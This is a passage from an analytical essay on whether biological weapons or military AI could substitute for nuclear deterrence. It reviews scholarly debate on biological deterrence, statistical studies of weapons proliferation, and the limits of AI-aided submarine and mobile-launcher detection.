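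However, habit cannot explain several decisions that reversed earlier policy. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's arrangements for delivering American nuclear bombs, which will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. The United States is developing a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile that it promised in 1992 not to build. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. China built three silo fields in its north that did not replace older systems. Most of these governments made their decisions when drones, cyberweapons and AI were already prominent in their military planning.

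These choices mostly concern the threats that governments see now. A leader can sensibly order more warheads in 2026 and still be wrong about what will deter an enemy in 2045. The weapons' long service lives don't guarantee that governments will still rely on them then, because a government can retire a submarine early.

All nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their nuclear forces in 2025. The clearest sign of replacement would be a state cutting its nuclear force because it had a biological or AI alternative. Armed forces are adding AI to their nuclear systems. As far as outsiders can tell, they use it mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

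The large nuclear reductions of the past had causes other than biological weapons or AI. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, cut their arsenals as the Cold War ended, mostly under treaties. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It dismantled its six weapons around 1990, when the war on its borders was ending and apartheid was close to collapse. It also had a secret chemical and biological weapons programme at the time, which it could in principle have kept as a substitute, but it closed the programme within a few years.

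### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries have never tried to build a nuclear weapon, so the behaviour of the nine governments that have one may be a biased sample. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 42 states that are giving nuclear weapons a greater role in their defence, including allies of nuclear-armed states, and finds that a growing majority of states reject them. Some of that majority face no enemy that nuclear weapons would deter, so the states that do face one are more informative.

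In Europe, those states are mainly seeking another country's protection. Germany and several others indicated in 2025 that they would like arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. In March 2026 Macron announced that France was already in talks with Germany and Britain. Under this initiative, France could station nuclear weapons in other European countries. SIPRI links the broader insecurity to fraying relations between the United States and its allies. Even Britain depends on the United States, since it draws its missiles from a shared American stock.

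French protection has the same credibility problem as American protection. France is closer to the danger than the United States, which may make its promise more believable, but it stockpiles fewer than 300 warheads against Russia's 4,400. A country that trusted neither promise would have to consider building its own bomb.

The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on an outcome at a review conference for the third time in a row. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that people including some world leaders now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack, but he thinks that relying on them more would make nuclear war more likely.

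### Lessons from Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine is the usual example of what happens to a country without nuclear protection. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. It sent the warheads to Russia by 1996, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the weapons, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed to take over and maintain the arsenal under pressure from both Russia and the United States to give it up.

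NATO countries have avoided fighting Russia directly in Ukraine, and their leaders have cited fear of nuclear war as one of the main reasons. But Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop those countries from arming Ukraine or make Ukraine surrender. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 Ukraine also attacked the air bases of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia then moved some of the aircraft to remote airfields, as UNIAN's *Рекорд за 9 років* describes.

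The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk's company SpaceX has intermittently restricted the military satellite service that Ukraine uses to launch drones and intercept attacks. The lesson for allies of the United States may be that a country that relies on someone else's satellites or warheads can lose access to them when it needs them.

American forces have struck Iran, which had no nuclear weapon when the 2026 war began, while nobody has attacked North Korea, which has perhaps 60 warheads. The comparison is evidence that nuclear weapons deter attack, though North Korea's large artillery force within range of Seoul and its long border with China discouraged an attack even before it had warheads. Iran's missiles, drones and position beside the Strait of Hormuz evidently did not deter an attack, which suggests that conventional substitutes for nuclear weapons may be unreliable.

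A government watching Iran might equally decide that trying to build a bomb is the dangerous part. A first strike is most likely to succeed before the target has any warheads to retaliate with. If a weapons programme takes five years and carries a 15 per cent chance of attack each year, the chance of an attack before it finishes is about 56 per cent. That should discourage a state starting from nothing under close observation, but a state that could finish in six months, or hide the work, might conclude from the same war that it should build a bomb.

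### Whether deterrence ever worked

An older and more basic objection is that nuclear weapons may not be the reason the great powers have not fought a major war with each other since the 1950s. The Second World War had already shown them how destructive conventional war could be. The Soviet Union and the United States had no territorial dispute with each other, and trade has since made war more expensive. If these factors were enough to prevent a major war, governments have credited their nuclear arsenals with a peace that would have held without them.

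The record supports only limited confidence either way. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, great powers would start a war once every 40 years on average. The chance of 70 years without one would be about 17 per cent, which is lucky but unremarkable. If they would start one every 20 years, the chance would fall to 3 per cent, and nuclear weapons would look like a much better explanation than luck. Historians could argue for either rate, since wars in earlier centuries came in clusters and no two periods are alike.

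Attacks on nuclear-armed states are more direct evidence. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when their leaders had good reason to think Israel had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, during the most serious fighting between the two countries in decades. Haggag thinks that conflict challenges the logic of deterrence.

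Defenders reply that nuclear weapons are meant to prevent attacks on a state's survival, and these attacks were all more limited. Egypt and Syria wanted back land they had lost in 1967, and Argentina never threatened London. India and Pakistan took deliberate steps to keep their conflict conventional. Nobody has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state. This reply is reasonable, but if deterrence covers only national survival, nuclear-armed states can still face border wars, air strikes and the occupation of remote territory. Defenders also risk redefining survival after each attack, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

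Nuclear threats have an even weaker record of changing what other states are already doing. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that such coercion typically fails for two reasons. A target with its own second-strike capability can expect the state making the threat to back down, and the norm against using nuclear weapons makes the threat less believable even against a target without that capability. This explains why Russia has had difficulty frightening Ukraine's supporters. The argument does little to weaken the narrower claim, because a government facing conquest would have much less to lose by retaliating.

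The hardest objection to answer is that deterrence may have worked so far partly through luck. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year, there would still have been about an even chance of getting through the past 70 years without a disaster. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size, which would mean a 63 per cent chance of failure over the next century. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls nuclear deterrence "uncertain and unsustainable" in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). A government can agree with him and still keep its arsenal, because disarming alone would remove its means of retaliation and leave most of the danger in place.

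## Whether a biological threat can assure retaliation

A state that relied on biological weapons would have to convince its enemies that it could absorb an attack and still do unacceptable harm in return. The political scientist Susan Martin thinks even small states could do this. Because biological weapons are easier to acquire than nuclear ones, she expects them to protect more countries and to change world politics more deeply than nuclear weapons did. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons and international security, describes and opposes her argument in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003). He accepts that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one under the right conditions, but doubts that a state could count on those conditions when it needed to retaliate.

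Koblentz made the argument again in March 2015, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists roundtable on Seth Baum's proposal to use non-contagious biological weapons for some of the deterrence that nuclear weapons now provide. He objected that the effects of biological weapons are uncertain, that defences against them exist, and that the secrecy protecting them prevents a believable threat.

### An uncertain punishment

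Planners know from long experience and many tests what a nuclear explosion does. The effects of a biological weapon are delayed and vary with the weather, the surroundings and the victims' resistance. Koblentz points out that states have little experience using such weapons and cannot test them realistically without experimenting on large numbers of people.

An aggressor can reduce this uncertainty by waiting for a good moment, but a retaliating state has to act when and where the enemy's attack leaves it able to. In his contribution to the roundtable, the medical historian Martin Furmanski (2015) stresses that several separate conditions can each change the effect by orders of magnitude, so a few unfavourable ones can make an attack fail. American officers learned this during the US programme of 1942 to 1969, and Furmanski says that the only service keen on the weapons was the Chemical Corps,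 which sponsored them. He also distrusts the best-known casualty estimates, because they typically describe the worst case and some of the people who produced them needed to impress politicians to keep their budgets.

An unreliable weapon can still deter, as the earlier first-strike example illustrates. Furmanski and Koblentz have shown only that biological retaliation would not be assured, which doesn't mean it would never deter anyone. But the weapon's owner must also be willing to rely on it. If a government gave up a missile submarine for a weapon that works one time in ten, its survival would depend on whether a one-in-ten chance of retaliation was enough to deter its enemy.

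### Vaccines, treatment and time to prepare

A government can vaccinate people against a disease before an attack and treat them in the days or weeks between infection and serious illness, but neither measure protects against a nuclear blast. Koblentz argues that a country need not keep all these defences at full readiness, because knowing that it could use them may be enough to make an adversary doubt its own biological deterrent.

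Furmanski's evidence comes from the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. At a Senate office building, staff recognised the danger at once, those exposed took antibiotics immediately, and none fell ill. At two postal centres, nobody realised what had happened until seven workers developed the inhaled form of the disease. Doctors had expected about 90 per cent of such patients to die, but only two of the seven did. Once the other exposed workers started antibiotics, no more became ill, although earlier evidence had suggested that new cases would keep appearing for two or three months.

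This is good evidence that treatment after exposure works, but not that it would work after a large attack, because officials had to treat a limited number of people in a few known places, with a drug they already had. After an attack on several cities, they would have to reach millions of people within days. The American swine flu campaign of 1976, which Furmanski cites, was fast, but the 40 million people it immunised in three months were less than a fifth of the population.

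Koblentz's own figures suggest that governments find preparation difficult. In December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, the United States set out to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers and medical workers against smallpox. The armed forces vaccinated more than 500,000 people, but the civilian campaign had reached fewer than 40,000 of its intended 440,000 by late 2003. The Pentagon had begun an anthrax vaccination programme in the 1990s, but by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the series of six injections. A new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, though companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than one.

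Koblentz thinks that biological warfare strongly favours the attacker, because weapons are cheaper and quicker to develop than defences. This seems to contradict his claim that defences undermine the weapons as a deterrent, but both can be true if the attacker's advantage comes from surprise. A state that retaliates has less chance of achieving surprise than one that strikes first, because its enemy chose when to start the war and could prepare for the reply.

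The first-strike condition shows how much that could matter. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 0.3 chance of destroying a hidden biological stock. If the stock survived, it had a 0.3 chance of working and causing harm of 1,000, so it deterred attacks for any prize below 700. Now suppose the attacker first spends 20 on vaccines, medicines and warning systems, which reduce the harm by 90 per cent. The threshold falls to (20 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 100)/0.3, or about 137. The numbers are again invented, and a 90 per cent reduction would require the attacker to know which disease to prepare for.

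### A threat that must stay secret

The owner of a biological weapon therefore wants to keep its enemy ignorant, but an enemy that doesn't know about the weapon won't be deterred by it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a weapon able to do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100. If the state proves that the weapon exists, the rival becomes certain of the threat but may also learn enough to reduce the harm to 100. In that case the expected harm is still 100, and the state has gained nothing. Proving that it had an equivalent nuclear weapon would raise the expected harm from 100 to 1,000.

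A state might avoid this problem by letting rumours spread about a biological programme, much as Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons but leaves its neighbours in little doubt. Because no vaccine protects against a nuclear weapon, Israel's neighbours lack a defence that is open to a country worried by biological rumours, which can at least start vaccinating against the likeliest diseases.

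Two governments seem to have tried biological deterrence while keeping their weapons secret. Koblentz cites reports that in the late 1960s North Korea's leaders behaved aggressively because they thought their new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and the North Koreans then became more cautious.

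During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had authority to launch them if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995, from Iraqi officials, so it could not have deterred them during the war. It still carried much of the danger of an automatic deterrent, because coalition aircraft were bombing Iraqi communications and nobody on the coalition side knew that cutting off a missile commander might lead to a biological attack.

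Secrecy is also fragile protection because one person can end it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the Soviet programme, went to the United States in 1992. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's unconventional weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995. A defector who describes a biological arsenal can tell the enemy which vaccines and medicines to stockpile, whereas a description of a nuclear missile does not help anyone survive its explosion.

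### How hard it is to build one

In *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, Baum noted that two of his critics in the roundtable seemed to disagree about how hard biological weapons are to develop. Biosecurity researcher Gigi Kwik Gronvall had written that most countries have the technical ability, while Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had described states and other groups repeatedly trying and failing. If Gronvall was right, encouraging biological deterrence could spread the weapons widely, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggested that few attempts to develop them would succeed. Baum said he did not know how to reconcile the two accounts.

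They may have had different weapons in mind. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a dissertation on the spread of chemical and biological weapons, draws on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work to distinguish crude weapons for small-scale use, which many states could produce, from weapons that could reliably cause mass casualties. Developing the second kind presents scientific, financial and organisational obstacles comparable to those of a nuclear programme. Iraq abandoned its first attempt in the 1970s mainly because it had made too little progress.

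Only two biological weapons programmes, the American and the Soviet, aimed at casualties on a nuclear scale and were large and sophisticated enough to cause them. The American programme employed about 3,400 people during the Cold War, and the Soviet one as many as 65,000. Iraq's later programme was much cheaper, at $100 million to $200 million by an American intelligence estimate, but it did not produce anything comparable. So far, biological weapons that might replace a nuclear deterrent have been available only to countries that could also afford nuclear weapons.

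### Law and inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention allows no exceptions, so states would have to leave, amend or break it to have a biological deterrent. In *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence*, Brett Edwards (2015), who studies biological weapons control, defends Baum's article as a thought experiment that a scholarly journal was right to publish. But he worries that reopening one complete ban could damage others. He adds that experts had spent years on how to enforce the biological weapons ban and often neglected to explain why it should exist, which left room for the "false allure" of biological deterrence.

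The law also makes the secrecy problem worse, because a government that threatened biological retaliation would have to admit to a violation before anyone attacked it, and might lose allies as a result. Baum's proposal could in principle remove this difficulty by making some of the weapons legal, but owners would still have a military reason to hide what they had, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that they had kept within the limits. Civilian laboratories and companies also have secrets to protect, and Koblentz notes that the safeguards they need also help cheats. Negotiators failed to agree on a verification protocol for the convention, and verification is still insufficient, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2*. Counting weapons would help little, because a small sample of living organisms can replace a large stock.

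Baum told Gronvall, who had asked about the ban, that if he had to choose, he would accept harm to the treaty system rather than risk a global catastrophe from nuclear war, unless that harm could itself lead to a global catastrophe. He hoped that nobody would have to choose. Given what Koblentz and Furmanski had argued, the choice does not seem to be a real one, because giving up the ban would not provide a dependable deterrent.

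Baum conceded most of the military argument. In the roundtable he called the points about unpredictability and defence "well taken" and asked whether better technology might one day change them. He said he had never meant states to pick one weapon, since small nuclear arsenals could be part of the mixture, and he discouraged governments from acting on the idea before more thorough study. The journal that published his article then held a symposium on it. In his reply, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (2015), Baum welcomed the criticism as useful for refining the concept. He went further in *Debate Page*, his own record of the exchange, where he wrote that biological weapons are "not so promising after all".

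### What past programmes were for

If biological weapons made good deterrents, some government should have tried to use them openly for deterrence. The Soviet Union had the largest programme in history and developed several ways of attacking distant targets, yet it classified this work more strictly than its nuclear weapons. Koblentz quotes the policy analyst John Steinbruner, who suggested that Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken Western European cities so that an army could occupy them. That is speculation, but it would explain the secrecy better than deterrence does.

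The white minority governments of South Africa and Rhodesia developed biological weapons for the much narrower purposes of assassination, sabotage and fighting African nationalist guerrillas. Both ended their programmes as majority rule approached, partly to keep the weapons from their successors. South Africa closed its biological programme soon after it dismantled its nuclear weapons, but we can infer little from that about whether biological weapons could have replaced nuclear ones, because South Africa had not designed the biological programme to deter a foreign army.

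The United States investigated using biological weapons to kill on a very large scale, but gave them up. By 1969 American officials thought nuclear weapons were enough both for strategic deterrence and for deterring a biological attack. They also worried that their own programme would encourage poorer countries to copy it. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* recounts that President Nixon also expected renouncing biological weapons to soften criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. His decision is evidence that a nuclear power could do without biological weapons, but not that they would be useless to a country with no other deterrent.

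In the 1970s, researchers at SIPRI wrote that they knew of no poor country that had argued for the "poor man's deterrent". Poor Toulabi has found one public exception since, a 1988 speech by Rafsanjani. He reads it as a response to Iraq's gas attacks, and thinks Rafsanjani wanted weapons that would deter an enemy from using similar ones. Koblentz allows that biological weapons might work in this limited way, discouraging biological attack without protecting a country against invasion.

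Malet and Rogers write in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas* that neither Imperial Japan nor Saddam Hussein's Iraq used biological weapons as a last resort when enemies attacked its territory. If desperate governments hold back, threats of biological retaliation become harder to believe. Iraq is weaker evidence for this than it seems, however, because the regime survived in 1991 and had no biological weapons left by the 2003 invasion.

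### Do states treat the weapons as substitutes?

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang found that states generally seek these weapons as complements. In a 2014 study of up to 187 countries between 1945 and 2000, they recorded which of the three kinds of weapon each country had or was pursuing each year. They then estimated how having or pursuing one kind changed the chance that a country would start pursuing another. Some versions of the analysis also allowed for income, treaty membership, allies, borders and domestic unrest.

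Horowitz and Narang reported their results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means a country is twice as likely to start a programme in a given year, and 0.5 means half as likely. If biological weapons replaced nuclear ones, a country that had them should be less likely to start a nuclear programme, and the ratio should be below 1. They found no such reduction, but they did find that having nuclear weapons cut the chance of starting a biological programme almost to zero. They took this as support for the idea of a poor man's atomic bomb.

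Poor Toulabi found serious errors in their data. The file they used for the statistics gave seven countries different dates from those in the published article, and left out programmes in another seven. He compiled a new dataset from a wider range of sources and repeated the analysis, using their coding for a few countries where he could not find enough information.

| Effect measured, without control variables | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
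|---|---|---|
| Having nuclear weapons, on starting a biological programme | Almost 0 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Pursuing nuclear weapons, on starting a biological programme | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Having biological weapons, on starting a nuclear programme | 2.6 (not significant) | 3.6 |
| Pursuing biological weapons, on starting a nuclear programme | 2.5 | 1.6 (not significant) |

The near-zero figure disappears in the new analysis. Poor Toulabi had already given a reason to distrust it, because most nuclear powers in the original data had biological weapons before they had nuclear ones. A state that already has a biological programme cannot start its first one, so the absence of a new programme after it builds a nuclear bomb does not show that it has lost interest. The claim that nuclear weapons satisfy the demand for biological ones therefore rests on weaker evidence than the published study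 suggested. Several nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, kept chemical or biological programmes for decades.

The new figures do not support substitution either, since states with biological weapons were more likely to start nuclear programmes. But this result rests on very few cases, as only four countries in Poor Toulabi's data had biological weapons while pursuing nuclear ones, and of these only the Soviet Union and Israel had the biological weapons first. The evidence about poverty is broader. In both analyses, national income made no substantive difference to whether a country sought any of the three kinds of weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that biological weapons appeal mainly to poor countries.

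Poor Toulabi also compared the circumstances in which states began chemical and biological programmes. States that did so for protection usually faced a rival with similar weapons or a stronger conventional army, and seldom faced a nuclear-armed one. Others faced serious unrest at home and no great threat from abroad. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about 80% less likely to start a biological programme, though this must be partly because states with no interest in the weapons found it easy to join. The Soviet Union also joined, but violated the convention.

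### What engineering could change

Baum's question about future technology is fair, because the defences Furmanski describes work best against known diseases. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* warns that no detection system can guarantee early identification of a new agent, and that medicines take time to develop, make and distribute. An engineered agent might therefore cause some of the harm that vaccines and antibiotics now prevent.

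A new agent is dangerous because the target does not know what to prepare for, so the owner would have even more reason to keep it secret. A demonstration would show that the threat was real, but it would probably give the target a sample to study. The owner would also have trouble being sure that the agent would work, because no laboratory can fully reproduce what happens when a disease reaches a large human population.

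Better selectivity might reduce blowback, the harm that an attack does to the attacker's own side. Blowback can be serious. In 1941, Japanese troops apparently caught the cholera that Japan had spread. Malet and Rogers describe an outbreak of tularemia at Stalingrad as a Soviet attack on German forces that also infected Soviet troops and civilians, though the outbreak may have been natural. They doubt that engineering will solve the problem, because organisms reproduce and mutate. An engineered pathogen might become harmless or might overcome the vaccines meant to protect its owner.

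A more transmissible disease would make widespread harm more likely, because the harm would depend less on how well the first attack went. But the state using it could not control its spread, and so could not promise to spare its allies, its neighbours or its own people. Greater transmissibility also conflicts with selective targeting, because a disease confined to a chosen group has fewer people through whom to spread.

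### Working out who attacked

Engineering the agent would not show a victim who had sent it. Aum Shinrikyo made about a dozen attempts to spread biological agents between 1990 and 1995, and the authorities learned of them only years later, during the trial of the cult's leaders. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI took until 2008 to name Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American military laboratory, as the sole attacker. The FBI traced the anthrax partly because it came from a recognised strain that his laboratory used. Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence.

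A state that retaliates with biological weapons can announce that it has done so, and has every reason to. But because biological attacks are hard to trace, a state known to have such weapons would also be suspected of attacks it had not made. Koblentz connects this to an old nuclear worry, the "catalytic war", in which a third party secretly provokes two countries into fighting. Fear of such a war faded in the 1970s, partly because radars and satellites could show where a missile came from, but nothing comparable exists for tracing disease.

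The Nautilus Institute's *Asia Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence* points out that a government might mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, or use one to hide an attack. For political reasons, governments already accuse each other of causing or planning outbreaks. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine planned to spread disease through migratory birds, and Chinese officials had earlier suggested that COVID-19 came from an American army laboratory. In her later article, Biberman warns that repeated false alarms make governments less willing to respond to a real attack.

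### The pandemic threat under the same tests

A weak state that threatened to release a contagious disease would avoid some of these problems, and it would want everyone to know it was responsible. In the earlier example, a chance of release of just over 2 per cent was enough to deter an invader that stood to gain 20 from invading and lose 1,000 if the disease was released.

The threat is weaker if the invader can protect itself. If vaccines and border controls reduced the invader's loss to 100, the chance of release would have to exceed 20 per cent to deter it, so a desperate regime would need to be much more convincing. A rich invader could probably protect its people better than the weak state could protect its own. The disease would then do the most harm in the country that made the threat and in poor countries that had no part in the conflict.

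Those other countries would become its enemies. A nuclear threat against one invader leaves most of the world fairly safe, at least from its direct effects. A pandemic threat gives every government a reason to find and destroy the stock, or help another government do so, which raises the value of a successful disarming first strike for dozens of states at once. The punishment would also be slow, because epidemics take time to grow. American troops took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in 2003, before most epidemics would have become large. The threat could still deter an invader that looked further ahead, but it would not stop an invasion already under way.

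Iraq's orders of 1991 are the nearest precedent, though nothing suggests that they involved a disease meant to spread worldwide. They show that a frightened government may let junior commanders decide whether to launch and keep that arrangement secret. If the weapons had carried a contagious agent, a mistaken launch by one of those commanders could have killed people on every continent.

### Present programmes and attackers who want no bargain

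The State Department's assessment of Russia, Iran and North Korea could be wrong, because intelligence agencies have found biological programmes unusually hard to judge. In 1990 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, said ten foreign countries had or might have biological weapons programmes. By 2002 official American estimates had reached 13. Poor Toulabi considers such figures badly inflated, and by his count only a handful of states still had or were pursuing chemical or biological weapons in 2010. Inspectors who entered Libya after 2003 found that its long-suspected biological programme did not exist. Koblentz told Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, that every American allegation about Iraq's biological activities before the 2003 invasion had been wrong.

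Agencies have also erred in the other direction, and had serious trouble assessing both the Soviet programme and Iraq's before 1991. There are now more places to hide a programme. Biberman cites a survey that found at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, operating, under construction or planned across 27 countries. Only one of those countries had effective oversight of research that could also serve a weapons programme.

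The Pentagon currently treats biological weapons as something to deter. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes a March meeting where more than 100 senior figures discussed a new framework for deterring them. Kadlec, who gave the main speech, is the official responsible for policy on both nuclear deterrence and biological defence.

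Some possible attackers cannot be deterred under any such framework, because deterrence relies on an opponent holding back to stay safe. Koblentz observes that a few extremist religious groups might welcome massive retaliation as part of the final battle they hope to start. Others have no territory to lose, or may expect to stay anonymous. Even a group that wants to survive is hard to threaten if nobody knows where it is. Malet and Rogers think such groups are unlikely to get biological weapons from governments, since governments could not control how the groups used them.

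Governments that cannot rely on threats may try to strike first. A 1995 White House directive ranked no goal above keeping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists. The United States first acted on that policy in 1998, when it attacked a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that officials linked to al-Qaeda. Some officials doubted the intelligence and the legal grounds. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what they would say if they spared the factory and somebody then released nerve gas in the New York subway.

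## Whether AI could find and stop enough of a nuclear force

In a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, "The end of mutual assured destruction?", Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani concluded that AI probably will not make nuclear retaliation unreliable. They expect AI to get better at finding and disabling weapons, but they think an attacker would still have to destroy or stop nearly all of them at about the same time, with a plan it had never fully rehearsed, while the defender worked to thwart it.

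They told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that as long as a country's rivals could retaliate, a large lead in AI would not let it force them to give way on the matters they care about most. The United States already faces this limit with Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

### Submarines

An attacker has to find every missile submarine on patrol, keep track of each one and sink them all at nearly the same moment. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could make the attack fail. Seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so navies mostly listen for sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

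*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better data processing may not solve the problem of finding submarines. Searching for a moving submarine always involves luck, because it may enter water the searcher has already covered. If T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T). That chance is 63 per cent after one sweep. Reaching 95 per cent takes about three sweeps, and 99 per cent takes more than four.

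False alarms make the search harder. Suppose a navy's sensor system checks a million sounds an hour for submarines and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 100,000 checks. It would produce 240 false alarms a day, when there might be a dozen real submarines. Software that made a tenth as many mistakes would still produce 24. Operators could require stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real submarines. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can lose its targets however much computing power it has.

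A navy could avoid the search by following each submarine from its port, as American attack submarines did in the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier then and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage. Russia's newest submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and the US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

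Underwater drones could follow a nuclear-armed submarine, and AI would help them navigate and make decisions alone. Their limited endurance is harder to solve. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about 12 days. British submarine patrols reportedly last five months or more, so drones would have to take over from one another wherever the submarine went. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones if they can signal over 10 kilometres, plus many more in transit or repair. Doubling the signalling range would cut the number to 25,000, but the submarine could hear the louder signal more easily.

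Other sensors are designed to detect the submarine's wake or hull. Radar satellites may be able to detect the faint surface pattern that a submarine leaves when it moves fast in shallow water. But missile submarines move slowly and deep, and Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably track them in the open ocean. Lasers reach a depth of about 200 metres, according to the *Non acoustic Sub Detection Primer*, though some people expect that to increase to 500. Magnetic detectors have to fly low or operate under water, so each one covers little ocean.

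Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the main technologies for detecting submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection. He considers the improvement incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warming seas may also be making submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled how warming affects underwater sound and found that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

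Some researchers are much less confident that submarines can stay hidden. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked whether future science will make the oceans transparent, and warned in the subtitle that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a London university, likewise predicts that networks of intelligent drones and new sensors will leave submarines fewer places to hide. The disagreement is partly about time, because Sanchez assessed technologies that people can already describe, while Bradbury and colleagues asked about science that does not yet exist.

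New sensors also protect submarines. Russia and China keep their missile submarines mainly in waters close to home, known as bastions, where ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can search for intruding submarines. Stefanick treats this as a race between two random searches. If the defender's sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender finds the intruder first 75 per cent of the time. An intruder that finds a missile submarine is still in danger, because the submarine can lead it past the sensors. Clark and Walton, writing for the Hudson Institute, worry that such defences could stop American submarines from tracking Russian ones at all. A defender can also play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy.

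### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their land-based missiles on large trucks that can disperse in a crisis. An attacker would have to locate all of them deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours, while also attacking its other targets.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than submarines because much of the data already exists. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software can learn to recognise launchers from pictures of those China parades through Beijing. Even before the recent advances in AI, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) concluded that the search was getting faster, cheaper and better.

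An attacker does not need to know a launcher's exact position if the area it could be in is small enough to cover with warheads. But that area grows with the square of the time since the launcher was last seen. Suppose, using invented figures, that a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and one warhead disables any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres.

| Time since last sighting | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed |
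|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,830 square kilometres | 57 |
| 10 minutes | 314 square kilometres | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 79 square kilometres | 2 |

Trucks mostly keep to roads, so the real areas would be smaller, but shortening the gap in satellite coverage would still help a great deal. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal, argues that analysts have played down gaps of tens of minutes, during which launchers could move tens of kilometres unseen. The launcher can also keep moving while the warhead is in flight, which takes about half an hour for a missile from another continent. But Pimpale points out that a submarine's missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

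Defenders can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, hiding launchers in tunnels, moving them under cloud or at night, and building decoys. With four convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers, an attacker facing ten-minute gaps would need 3,500 warheads, nearly the whole American stockpile. With five-minute gaps it would need only 1,000, so decoys alone do not guarantee that the launchers survive. Decoys also stop working if software can distinguish them from real launchers.

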